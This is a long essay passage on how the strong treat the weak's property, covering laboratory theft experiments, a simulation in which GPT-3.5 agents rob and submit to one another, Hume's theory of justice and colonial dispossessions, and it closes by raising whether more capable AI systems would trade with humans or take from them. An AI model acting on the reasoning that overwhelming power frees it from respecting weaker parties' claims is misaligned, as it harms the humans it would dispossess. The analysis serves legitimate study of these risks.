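The results also varied by country. In the version with only private protection, 38% of American students stole nothing in the first period, compared with 29% in Austria, 20% in Mexico and South Korea, and 7% in Mongolia. About 70% of individual votes in Austria favoured compulsory contributions, compared with only about 30% in Mongolia. Campos-Ortiz and colleagues found that students from countries with more trust stole less at first, and that those from countries with better government voted more often for compulsory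 contributions. Five countries are too few to separate the effects of trust and government from those of other differences between the countries. But the students all faced the same incentives, so the differences are evidence against the idea that incentives alone determine who takes.

The experiments with the fewest rules had the worst results. In *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, Powell and Wilson (2008) created a state of nature in the laboratory and tested the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that people would unanimously agree to a contract against theft. Smith and colleagues adapted the design to test whether people would form groups for protection, as the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought one such group would eventually dominate and keep order.

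Smith and colleagues ran twelve sessions, each with six students from George Mason University. A short quiz determined how many units each student started with, from 19 to 29. Students earned money only from units they were not using for attack or defence. An attacker with o units of offence had an o/(o + d) chance of beating a target with d units of defence. Everyone could chat throughout the 40 minutes. In half the sessions, students could also form groups, which automatically pooled their members' defence and let members lend one another units of offence.

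Forming groups did not increase cooperation. The share of units earning money averaged 28% in sessions with groups and 35% in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A student with an average endowment of 24 units who kept them all earning money throughout would have made about $44, but the average student made $14.50. In one session all six students joined the same group but kept robbing each other as much as before. The rules may have contributed, because members could attack one another and groups could not expel anyone.

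When peace came, it began with a proposal in the chat to stop attacking. In one of the sessions without groups, the students backed their truce with a threat that "if someone gets greedy everyone else will just steal from them", and nobody attacked again. This is close to Boehm's account of foragers. In another session, all but one student seemed willing to stop, but that student barely answered the others and the truce never took hold. Talking was not enough in general, since Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between their sessions without groups and the eight that Powell and Wilson had run without chat.

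Experiments with students playing for small sums can show how a change of rules affects behaviour, because the experimenter can put similar people under different rules. The effect of compulsory protection is the best supported, since it appeared in two very different designs. The games are much weaker evidence of how much theft happens outside them. A farmer who is robbed may starve, but these students lost only a few dollars, so real victims have more reason to resist and real robbers have more to fear. The experimenter also served as a common arbiter in every session, making sure that votes were binding and that nobody used force outside the game. Apart from Wilson's elites and peasants, the players were close to equal in strength. None of them could destroy the others at little risk, as Athens could at Melos.

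### A state of nature with language models

Some researchers have begun to replace human subjects with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Yang and colleagues put nine agents run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into a simulated world. Each agent began with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. Instructions to the model described each agent's strength, aggressiveness and greed. The victim of a robbery could resist, or concede and accept the robber as a superior who would protect it from others.

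At first, the agents often robbed one another. In all four baseline runs, they eventually came under a single ruler. Dai and colleagues report that the agents then became more peaceful, and compare this to Hobbes's account of how people leave the state of nature by submitting to a sovereign.

However, much of this result came from the simulation's rules. An agent that submitted to another could never withdraw, and if its superior later submitted to a third agent, both became that agent's subordinates. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise. Subordinates also could not refuse when their superior robbed them, so the peace did not make their property safe. GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than current models and had probably learned from many texts about Hobbes, so the simulation is poor evidence of how either people or more capable AI systems would behave. A better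 test would let subordinates rebel, and would measure how much the ruler took from them once it had no rivals.

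## Why the strong sometimes respect possession

People sometimes leave one another's goods alone even when no guards, allies or rulers protect them by force, because they share a *convention of possession*. Everyone expects whoever holds a thing to keep it, and each person goes along because the others do. The standard model of such a convention comes from biologists, who wanted to explain why many animals behave as if they owned their territory.

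### The Hawk–Dove game

Two parties want the same thing, worth V, and each decides whether to fight for it like a hawk or back down like a dove. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury of size C. If neither fights, they share. The table shows what one party can expect, first in general and then when V is 10 and C is 30.

| One party's choice | If the other fights | If the other yields |
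|---|---|---|
| Fight | (V − C)/2 = −10 | V = 10 |
| Yield | 0 | V/2 = 5 |

When C is larger than V, a party does best to fight an opponent who will yield and to yield to one who will fight. If nothing distinguishes the parties, the only stable pattern is for each to fight with probability V/C, or one third in the example. One meeting in nine then ends in a fight, and each party gains 3.3 on average.

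Suppose everyone fights for what they already hold and yields when someone else holds it. A holder who expects the intruder to yield gets 10 by standing firm and 5 by offering to share. An intruder who expects the holder to fight gets nothing by yielding and loses 10 on average by attacking. Neither can gain by breaking the rule, so it needs no enforcer. Someone who is the holder half the time averages 5. But if C were only 6, an intruder would gain 2 on average by attacking, and the rule would break down.

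The same reasoning supports the opposite rule, under which holders give up whatever an intruder wants, but animals almost never follow it. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, cite a survey of 100 papers in which 84 species favoured the holder and one favoured the intruder. Biologists have suggested that under the opposite rule no animal would keep anything long enough to benefit from it. They have also suggested that a holder may have an advantage in fighting, or may value the place more because it has already learned where the food is.

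### How much stronger the intruder has to be

If the intruder wins a fight with probability q, attacking is worth qV − (1 − q)C on average. This is better than yielding when

q > C/(V + C)

If the resource is worth 10 (V) and losing a fight does 30 in harm (C), the intruder attacks only if its chance of winning is above 75%. Hirshleifer's contest success function shows how much extra fighting effort it needs to reach that chance.

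| Cost of injury relative to the prize (C/V) | Chance of winning above which the intruder attacks | Fighting effort needed, as a multiple of the holder's (m = 1) | The same (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 3 |

Possession can therefore protect a somewhat weaker party, but not a much weaker one. An intruder that is certain to win will attack no matter how much a defeat would hurt it. Possession also protects less when fighting is more decisive. C in the formula is the intruder's own injury, so if good armour cut C from 30 to 5, the intruder would attack whenever its chance of winning was above one in three.

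Even below the threshold, the weaker holder is safe only if the intruder believes it will fight. If the intruder would win 60% of fights, a holder that fights back loses 14 on average, so once attacked it would do better to give way. The holder therefore needs a reputation for fighting anyway, whether from anger, habit or concern about the next intruder. This is one reason the fait accompli works so well among states.

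"The weaker party always yields" is also a stable rule in this game whenever C exceeds V, because a weaker party that resisted would lose on average. At 60%, either rule can last, and which one people follow depends on what they expect from experience. Above 75%, only the rule that favours the strong can last.

A strong party may have more at stake than the outcome of the fight. If robbing one neighbour led others to stop respecting the strong party's possessions, and it lost 10 or more as a result, it would not gain by attacking even if it were certain to win. A very weak victim cannot inflict that loss alone, so its safety depends on how other strong parties react.

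### Possession against a colour label

Fabbri and colleagues tested whether people settle on possession in particular or would settle on any visible difference. Their 474 participants, mostly students at LUISS Guido Carli University in Rome, played 30 rounds in groups of six and were randomly re-paired each round. Each pair played for 50 tokens, worth €1. If both fought, each lost 25. If only one fought, that player got all 50, and if neither did, each got 15. Players who ignored every difference between them would fight seven times in twelve and average about 6 tokens a round, compared with 25 if they all followed the same rule for which player fights.

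In three versions of the experiment, one player in each pair held the tokens before the contest. In one, the computer gave them out at random. In another, the players competed for them at a dull task of positioning sliders on a screen. In the third, they went to the first player to find a hidden code in a treasure hunt. In two other versions nobody held the tokens beforehand, and one player was labelled red and the other blue. The computer assigned the colours at random in one and according to who won the treasure hunt in the other. The instructions never mentioned property or possession.

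With random colours, only one of the 15 groups clearly settled on a rule about which colour should yield. In all three versions with possession, holders fought more often than intruders, and possession never led players to favour the intruder. Possession seems to act as a *focal point*, a solution that people settle on without an agreement because each expects the others to see it too.

Earning the position mattered as well. Fabbri and colleagues estimate that the odds of a holder fighting were about 40% lower when the tokens were a gift than when the holder had worked for them. A colour won in the treasure hunt produced about as much coordination as earned possession, and significantly more than possession of tokens handed out at random. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that possession is the better cue, but their results suggest that people respond at least as much to a fair way of deciding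 who gets priority. If so, a group whose only claim is having been there first is in a weaker position when newcomers do not think it has done anything to earn the land.

The students had also grown up under property law, so they may have brought the convention with them. They were equally strong, and their roles could change every round, so a player who yielded now had a good chance of being the holder soon. The biologist Alan Grafen pointed out that if a convention always leaves the same parties with nothing, those parties eventually have no reason to respect it.

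### Whalers' rules

Possession is sometimes unclear. If one boat harpoons a whale, the whale breaks free and another boat kills it, both crews can claim to have had it first. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how eighteenth- and nineteenth-century whalers settled such disputes on the open sea, where no state enforced rules of capture. British crews off Greenland hunted right whales, which are slow and docile. Their rule was that a whale belonged to a boat while a line attached the two, and anyone could take it if it got loose. American crews hunted sperm whales, which could drag an attached boat under. They let the first crew to harpoon a whale keep its claim while it stayed in pursuit. Ellickson argued that each community had found the rule that wasted the least in hunting its kind of whale.

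Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tested this idea with 144 American students in 24 groups of six. The students steered stick figures around a screen and threw lines at moving circles, which were worth a dollar each in the first 12 groups. If two players caught the same circle, each got 25 cents and the other 50 cents was lost. If three did, each got 11 cents. For twice the price, a player could throw a line that marked the circle in their colour, so players could follow the American rule. They worked in pairs for 13 rounds and then in groups of six for another 13, and could chat between rounds.

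Only three of the first 12 groups settled on a rule that wasted little, and all three were among the six groups with slow circles. In the last six rounds, these three averaged 1.8 strikes per round on a circle that someone else had already caught hold of, while the other three groups with slow circles averaged 8. The six groups with fast circles averaged 4.3, after an adjustment for the extra lines that fast circles require.

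Players in each of the three orderly groups proposed something close to the British rule in the chat, such as "first tag first serve!" In one of these groups, the other players agreed to steal only from a player called Green, who had been robbing them, and Green eventually stopped. But talk was not enough to create order, since members of at least one disorderly group had also agreed that stealing from each other left them all poorer.

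Wilson and colleagues suspected that the mix of people mattered, so they invited another 72 students in batches of twelve. After the rounds in pairs, they put the three pairs that had interfered with each other least into one group and the other three pairs into another, without telling the students. Over six rounds with slow circles, the well-behaved groups made an average of 9.3 wasteful strikes, while the badly behaved groups made 29.3, the same as the unsorted groups. A few people who kept taking were apparently enough to spoil the convention for everyone else. One of the badly behaved groups still cut its wasteful strikes from 12 a round to one.

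Five of the six well-behaved groups mainly followed the British rule, as Ellickson's theory predicts for slow prey. Wilson and colleagues then switched all six to fast circles for 13 more rounds. Order began to break down in three of the groups, and overall the groups did not use the American rule more than before. The experiment supports the idea that people can create property without an enforcer, but gives little support to the idea that they replace a rule when it stops working. Thirteen rounds may have been too few, since real whalers had decades.

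### Hume's account of property

David Hume described property as a convention more than two centuries before the biologists' model. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he starts from the fact that material possessions are scarce and easy to move. A thief can't take someone's peace of mind and gains nothing by destroying their health, but a stolen coat keeps the thief as warm as it kept its owner. People care most about themselves and their families, so they are always tempted to take from strangers.

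Hume's remedy is a general sense of common interest. I see that it will be in my interest to leave another person in possession of his goods, "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to ...", and he sees the same. Neither of us has to promise anything, just as two men rowing a boat keep time without a promise. Hume thought that languages and money arose in a similar way. The rule develops slowly, as people repeatedly suffer the consequences of breaking it. They restrain themselves out of self-interest, because they acquire more by preserving society than by robbing one another.

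Hobbes denied that property could exist without a common power. Hume's account explains how it could begin without one, and the whaling experiment shows that it sometimes does. But in Hume's account, I leave your goods alone so that you will leave mine alone, and I no longer have that reason if you could never take anything from me.

### Creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that usefulness is the only source of justice, and tests this by imagining conditions in which its rules would be useless. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to divide it up. People starving in a besieged city would take a neighbour's bread rather than die. A good man among ruffians would have to seize the nearest weapon, whoever owned it.

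He then imagines a species living among us that is rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us, even "upon the highest provocation". Hume says the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but we would not be under any restraint of justice towards them. They could not own anything against our will. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted at once, and "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

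In terms of the Hawk–Dove game, an attack on such creatures always succeeds and brings the attacker no later loss, so the risk of injury does not protect them. Hume describes them as rational but without property, so on his account being able to talk, plan and keep promises is not enough to be included in the convention. They would also need some power to make others worse off for excluding them.

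Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals, and his next example is the treatment of American Indians. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans over them "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing", and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and "even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that they were wrong to think the case applied. Even if it had applied, they would still have owed the Indians gentle treatment, so on Hume's own theory they did wrong. The example also shows that a duty of humanity may do little to protect the weak, since Hume reports that this last check on the strong failed along with the others. It can fail even when the strong group is not invincible but only believes it is.

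Hume's other example is women. He says many nations had reduced them to a similar slavery and made them incapable of owning property. He thinks men, when united, are strong enough everywhere to maintain this tyranny, but that women can commonly "break the confederacy" through charm and social skill and share the rights of society. This suggests that a weak group can gain rights without becoming stronger if individual members of the strong group have reasons to side with it. That could not work for a group that the strong never meet or do not care about. Hume exaggerated how well it had worked for women. In the England of his time, a wife's money and movable goods generally became her husband's.

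### Whether justice depends on the power to retaliate

The main reply to Hume is that a person's claim to justice does not depend on being able to hit back. If a traveller robs a paralysed man, the victim's helplessness makes the theft easier and, most people would say, worse. Hume can agree that the theft is cruel, but he cannot say it violated the man's rights if nobody would ever suffer for robbing him. Hume's requirement of "gentle usage" would also allow someone to take all of a weaker person's land, provided that the taker fed him afterwards.

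The problem affects any theory that bases justice on mutual advantage. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, discusses it as the vulnerability objection. The objection is that if justice requires people to share only with those who contribute more than they receive, then those who cannot contribute that much have no claim. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, rejects the accounts of Hobbes, Hume and John Rawls because of the people they exclude.

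In *Strategic Justice*, Peter Vanderschraaf answers that helping vulnerable people can itself be a convention. People might sustain it by shunning anyone who refuses to help. Suppose each able member of a community gains 4 a year from the help of other able members and gives up 1 to look after the helpless. If the others would expel a member who refused, he would lose 4 to keep 1, so he helps. But the able members would each have 4 instead of 3 if they all dropped the helpless from the arrangement. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* argues that Vanderschraaf's convention is not mutually advantageous, and that on Hume's theory it would create duties of humanity, not justice. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such theories cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that they protect them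 only in some circumstances. A model like Vanderschraaf's answers the first objection, because doing so only requires showing that protection is possible.

All this concerns what the strong ought to do. Hume may be wrong that the helpless have no claim of justice and still be right that the strong would ignore such a claim. A long record of robbery would not show that the robbers were entitled to what they took. To predict what the strong will do, we need to know whether they believe the weak have rights, and whether they will act on that belief when it goes against their interests.

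Fabbri and colleagues cite experiments in which one player can take another's money and the victim has no way to respond. The results suggest that people still respect others' property to some extent. Hume's limiting case therefore does not fully predict how people behave, at least towards other people and over small sums. It is unclear whether they would show the same restraint when the stakes are larger, or towards beings they do not see as equals.

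### Who counts as a possessor

Under a convention of possession, people leave a holder alone, but they still have to decide who can be a holder. The whalers' rules settled which crew owned a whale, and no crew thought the whale had a claim. A group can treat outsiders as the crews treated the whale. In the earlier example, where V is 10 and C is 30, evenly matched members lose 10 on average if they attack one another, so they respect one another's property. If they would win 95% of fights against a weaker group, each attack on it gains them 8 on average. A rule of "respect members and take from outsiders" is then as stable as one that protects everybody, and the strong are better off under it.

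Slave-owning societies had rules much like this. Roman law let a slave manage money and goods, sometimes a good deal of them, but his master owned them and could take them back. This is almost exactly what Hume meant by holding possessions only by permission. *Hume on Resentment* reads his thought experiment as describing a class of slaves whose interests do not count in the conventions that create duties of justice. In 1860 nearly four million people were slaves in the United States, where free citizens' property was well protected. That protection made the slaves' position worse, because it covered their owners' claims to them. The Constitution required states without slavery to return people who had escaped.

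Independent states respected such claims too. After the War of 1812, Britain agreed to pay the United States about $1.2 million for slaves who had left with British forces. The two governments had no authority above them, yet they upheld a rule that treated these people as property.

Hume thought rules of justice first covered a family, then a society of several families, and then separate societies that dealt with one another "for mutual convenience and advantage". But that motive gives strong groups a reason to include only those they have some use for. Governments today apply the territorial integrity norm to recognised states, so it gives little protection to a people without a recognised state. A strong party can follow every rule of property it recognises and still take everything a weaker group has, if it does not apply those rules to that group.

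## What happened when unequal peoples met

Hobbes had only second-hand reports about the peoples of America. Anthropologists have since counted killings in many societies without states, and historians have described what happened when much stronger peoples reached weaker ones. Both records have large gaps, but they cover events with far higher stakes than any laboratory experiment.

### Killing in societies without states

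In *War Before Civilization* (1996), Lawrence Keeley disputed the belief that such societies were peaceful, and Steven Pinker took the argument further in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker averaged the share of deaths caused by war at 21 prehistoric sites and got about 15%. His figure for the world in the twentieth century, counting genocides and man-made famines, was about 3%. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg replied in 2013 with a study of 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. More than half involved one killer and one victim, and most arose from personal disputes, so they classed only a minority as war.

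The figures vary so much partly because researchers include different societies. Widerquist and McCall (2017), in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy*, discuss a study of thirteen foraging societies in which fighting between groups killed a median of 164 people per 100,000 each year. The study included only two societies with little or no such fighting, although anthropologists have described at least thirteen. Adding the other eleven lowers the median to 20. Widerquist and McCall don't claim that 20 is the right figure, since adding violent societies would raise it again.

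Researchers also count different kinds of violent death. In another sample, violence caused no deaths among the Bakairi of Brazil and 55.5% of deaths among the Ache of Paraguay when they lived in the forest. Such counts often include infanticide, suicide and killings by outsiders. Violence caused 30% of deaths among the Hiwi of South America, but killings by other Hiwi caused only 7%. Among the Ache, only four homicides remain in a century if we leave out war, the killing of children and killings that the group approved.

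Keeley accepts that a few peaceful societies existed but thinks they were exceptions. He and others point out that killings usually fell once a state took control. Widerquist and McCall answer that killings often rose in the decades just before the takeover, as colonists attacked and displaced groups crowded into each other's territory. Nobody can settle the dispute by observation, because every ethnographer comes from a state and none has seen a people beyond the influence of all states.

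The evidence is good enough to show that stateless peoples are neither always violent nor naturally peaceful. It is much weaker on whether the strong take from the weak. A homicide rate doesn't show which side was stronger or whether the killers took anything, and nomadic foragers own little worth taking.

### Buying land in North America

European colonists, and later the United States, took nearly all of what is now the United States from its Indigenous peoples, but they fought for little of it. Kades points out in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that New England's colonists fought only two wars in their first century, when they acquired most of the region's land. The United States cleared what is now the Midwest with three battles, two of which it lost. Governments usually bought land by treaty. They had paid about $800 million by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute's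 *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*.

Kades argues that colonists bought land because fighting cost more. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, one in twelve of Plymouth Colony's men died, and more than half of its towns were damaged or destroyed. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that a war with the Indians could gain only land, which the country could buy for less. The new government did not follow this advice at first. Windisch (2018) describes how it treated the Indians of the Ohio Country as a conquered people because they had sided with Britain, and demanded huge amounts of land. The Indians united to resist and defeated American armies in 1790 and 1791.

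Kades illustrates the bargaining with a game in which a peaceful transfer of land creates gains worth 10. If both sides hold firm, they fight, and the United States gets 2 and the tribe gets nothing. If only the United States holds firm, it gets 9 and the tribe gets 1. If only the tribe holds firm, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. If neither holds firm, each gets 5. This is a Hawk–Dove game, so the United States could still end up with only 3 despite its stronger army. American negotiators used bluff, fraud and displays of military strength to get closer to 9.

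The Supreme Court also helped keep land prices low. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), it confirmed that only the government could buy Indian land, so a tribe that disliked the government's offer could not look for a better one.

Disease weakened the tribes more than any of these tactics. Kades cites an estimate that New England's Indian population fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675. Settlers also cleared forests and drove away game, which made nearby land less useful for hunting. With fewer warriors and less game, tribes had to accept lower prices for their land.

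*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish) places the treaties on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992), an economics thesis on the treaties, concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for land. The land sales therefore resemble the peaceful border changes in Fearon's model.

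### When raiding replaced trading

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Anderson and McChesney asked why Americans stopped buying land and began seizing it. Like Fearon, they expected both sides to prefer a deal unless fighting would bring few losses or agreement became difficult.

To test this, Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* summarises their data. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties stopped, and in 1871 Congress voted not to ratify any more.

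Their main explanation is the growth of a standing army. Settlers who wanted Indian land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to seek a peaceful solution. A large professional army let them leave the fighting to soldiers and the expense to taxpayers across the country. The army also created officers and officials "whose career and budgets were advanced by fighting wars", as Anderson put it in a later book (quoted in Birzer 2017, *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*).

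Deals also became harder to make as the frontier moved west. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that many eastern tribes were farmers whose neighbours recognised their claims to land. The Plains peoples followed bison herds over great distances, so it was less clear who had the right to sell which land. Some also had no leader who could commit everyone to an agreement.

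The model may also apply beyond relations between Indians and whites. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* uses it to explain when Plains tribes raided one another and when they traded, and argues that the evidence contradicts rival explanations based on culture. If so, this supports the "whoever the two are" part of the old claim.

The timing of the change fits the army explanation only loosely. Reason dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and the Independent Institute date it to the end of the Civil War. The United States had kept a small regular army since the 1780s, so these dates mark a change in its size and role. But the army shrank by about half in the decade after 1867, when fighting on the Plains was intense. Railways, the telegraph and far more settlers had also reached the West by then, and counts of treaties and battles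 can't separate their effects from the army's.

Even before the 1840s, frontier settlers had not paid the full cost of their wars. Kades quotes easterners who complained much earlier about paying for conflicts that frontiersmen had started. The larger army therefore increased a subsidy that settlers already received.

### Treaties that nobody enforced

A tribe that sold part of its land needed to know that settlers would not take the rest. The government often promised this but rarely made settlers comply. Soldiers under General Josiah Harmar drove squatters out of the Ohio Valley in 1785 and destroyed their buildings, but some came back even after the army had done this three times. An official in another territory doubted that even five of its militiamen would march against illegal settlers on public land.

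In Fearon's models, a state breaks its promise because it has grown strong enough to demand more. On the frontier, a promise could fail even when the government wanted to keep it, because individual settlers gained from breaking it. Tribal leaders had the same difficulty with young men who wanted revenge, so a few people on either side could start a war that most people on both sides wanted to avoid.

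But the government was not as helpless as it claimed. It enforced the ban on private land purchases much better than the ban on squatting. When Andrew Jackson proposed seizing the squatters' cattle, the War Department refused. Kades thinks it wanted to attract settlers by showing it would protect them, even from violence they had provoked. Carlos and colleagues find that even light settlement next to Indigenous land sped up further transfers, and that treaty terms worsened over time.

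Sometimes the government itself broke the agreement. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, but the Independent Institute reports that the government failed to pay what it owed. A crop failure in 1862 left the Santee desperate for food, and they tried to take the land back by force. They lost the war, and the government hanged 38 of them.

### The removal of the Cherokee

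The Cherokee of the Southeast did much of what American leaders had asked of them. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indians to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could sell the rest. The Cherokee farmed, ran schools, developed their own writing system and adopted a written constitution in 1827.

Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying in court against white people. After prospectors found gold there, the state gave the land to its citizens by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but nobody made the state obey. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, acting without their government's consent, signed a treaty that gave up the homeland for $5 million and land in the West. Soldiers enforced the treaty in 1838 against a nation of about 16,000 people, and by a common estimate some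 4,000 died as a result.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the essayist guive attributes the removal to racist ideology and to the government's inability to keep white intruders off Cherokee land. He argues that it was a mistake even from the American point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust later offers, which made the Indian wars worse. He may be right about the country as a whole, but the removal could still be profitable for the Georgians who demanded it, since those who won farms in the lottery did not have to pay for wars on the Plains thirty years later.

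### Tasmania and the Chatham Islands

Britain founded a colony in Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The colonists wanted pasture for sheep and had convicts to work for them, so they had little need for Aboriginal labour. Fighting intensified in the 1820s. In 1830 the governor sent some 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people out, but they captured only two. Soon afterwards, the colonist George Augustus Robinson persuaded about 200 survivors to surrender, and the authorities moved them to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive there in 1847. Many Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who had lived with sealers on nearby islands.

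guive regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that clearly served the interests of those who carried it out. He says negotiation was impossible because the islanders had no authorities to negotiate with. But Robinson did negotiate. His journal for 1831 records a promise to a leader called Mannalargenna that his people could stay in their own districts if they stopped attacking colonists. The authorities removed them anyway. The colony had someone to bargain with but did not keep the bargain.

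The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had given up killing one another many generations before 1835. That year about 900 Māori, whose better-armed neighbours had driven them from their own land, arrived with guns. The Moriori outnumbered them nearly two to one, and some wanted to fight, but a council decided to keep to their law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862, after years of killing, disease and slavery, only 101 Moriori were left. Their descendants survive today.

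The two peoples were related, and neither had a state. The invaders were stronger mainly because they had guns and were willing to use them. In the Hawk–Dove game, a holder who has publicly renounced fighting gives an intruder no reason to stay away. When a New Zealand court considered the islands in 1870, one of the conquerors testified that they had taken possession according to their custom. The court awarded the conquerors more than 97% of the land.

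### Ruling people in India and Mexico

The British in India took a great deal of money but comparatively little land. The East India Company, a trading company with its own army, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. It had few European employees and relied on Indian soldiers and landholders, so it needed the existing society to keep working. Even so, after a famine in 1770 that may have killed millions of people, the Company collected more tax in 1771 than it had in 1768.

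The Company also annexed Indian states, until resentment of its rule helped cause a huge rebellion in 1857. The British Crown then took over. Having learned how much harm resistance could do, the British became more restrained, and the Crown promised the remaining princes that it would not seize their territories. As guive notes, some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

The Spanish conquest of Mexico depended heavily on local people. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long resisted the Aztecs and saw them as the greater threat. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's defenders. The Spanish Crown later gave conquerors the right to demand tribute and labour from particular communities. Tlaxcala kept its own government and received special privileges,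 but it was now subject to a Spanish ruler it could not remove.

| Encounter | The stronger side's advantage | What it wanted | What it took | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokee, 1830s | Very large | Farmland and gold | The whole eastern homeland | A nation resettled in the West |
| Tasmania, 1803–1830s | Very large | Sheep pasture | The whole island | Descendants of a few survivors |
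| Moriori, 1835 | Guns and willingness to fight, but fewer people | A place to live, and labour | Nearly all the land and the people's freedom | A small community |
| India, from 1765 | Better finance and organisation, but very few people | Taxes and trade | Political control and much revenue | Most landholdings and hundreds of princely states |
| Mexico, from 1521 | Steel, horses and many local allies | Labour, tribute and silver | Political control, labour and much land | Many towns and some noble estates |

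### How well the explanations fit

What the stronger side wanted fits these differences better than the size of its advantage alone. The invaders of the Chathams were fewer than the Moriori and took nearly everything, while Britain, once it controlled India, left most land in Indian hands. Stronger groups removed the inhabitants of Tasmania and Georgia, where they wanted the land, and usually kept people in place where they wanted taxes or labour.

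However, demand for their labour did not always protect weaker peoples. On Hispaniola, the first Caribbean island the Spanish settled, colonists forced the Taíno to dig for gold. The population was probably several hundred thousand in 1492 and had fallen to about 26,000 by 1514, according to a count that year. The colonists replaced those who died with captives from other islands and later from Africa.

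Disease makes the cases hard to compare. Epidemics killed much of the Americas' population, whether or not anyone intended it, and settlers then occupied the emptied land. India had no comparable collapse, since its people had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. So part of the contrast between India and North America comes from disease rather than from a decision to spare one people and dispossess another. Carlos and colleagues cite recent work arguing that earlier scholars exaggerated the effects of European diseases. If so, conquest would account for more of the population loss.

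The Moriori case shows that near-total expropriation did not require racial ideology. But racial ideology did affect whom the strong would accept as neighbours. The Cherokee became farmers, which removed one of the usual excuses for taking their land, and Georgia expelled them anyway. Kades believes that costs explain most American policy, and that Europeans would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. That fits the general preference for buying land over fighting for it, but it does not explain why Georgians refused to accept Cherokees as fellow property owners.

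A government's control over its settlers seems to have mattered a great deal. The East India Company restricted where Europeans could live and own land in India until 1833, which kept out people who might have wanted to take land for themselves. The Spanish Crown passed laws in 1542 to limit the conquerors' power over Indigenous labour, but colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the Crown withdrew some of the most important limits. Both governments profited from keeping the people they ruled alive to pay taxes, but that protected the weak only when the government could also restrain its own people.

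### How complete the taking was

guive reads this history as evidence that total expropriation is rare. Neither the Mongols nor the Spanish seized all the property of the peoples they conquered, and the British left much property alone in India. He thinks the degree of expropriation tends to rise with the difference in sophistication between the two sides, and that the worst cases often involve groups that do not share a legal system.

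Carlos and colleagues emphasise instead that in the United States, settlers' property became more secure while the government increasingly disregarded Indigenous property. Respect for ownership grew only among people whom American law recognised as full owners. The Cherokee case also weakens guive's point about legal systems, since the Cherokee had treaties with the United States and had won in its Supreme Court.

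Both patterns appeared in California. During the gold rush that began in 1848, thousands of armed miners worked with almost no government. Kades cites research by John Umbeck, who found that the miners rarely fought and instead divided the land into claims of roughly equal value, because a gun made each man about as dangerous as the next. But this arrangement did not protect the Indians already living there. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 between 1846 and 1873, and that colonists and soldiers killed at least 9,400 of them.

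These two readings of history are compatible. Conquerors have seldom taken everything from everyone they ruled, but they have often taken nearly all the land of a people whose labour they did not need.

The surviving records probably make the strong look more restrained than they were. Friedman (2014) warns that many small attacks in the American Indian Wars went unrecorded, so adding up known events cannot give a reliable death toll. Kades relies on an estimate of 5,172 Indians killed by violence in the whole United States, which is less than Madley's minimum for California alone. Groups that conquerors destroyed early may be missing from the records altogether because they did not survive long enough to sign treaties or appear in court. Some bias runs the other way, because chroniclers have little to write about when neighbours leave each other alone.

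In 1862, Moriori elders listed the people who had been alive in 1835 and marked those whom the invaders had killed. If the invaders had killed everyone, historians would have had to rely mainly on the conquerors' account.

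## Whether more capable AI systems would trade with humans or take from them

In the historical cases, conquerors usually kept a people in place when they wanted its labour and removed it when they wanted only its land. A similar distinction matters in the debate about AI systems much more capable than humans. Nobody has yet observed how such systems treat people who cannot stop them, so both sides argue from economic models and comparisons with history.

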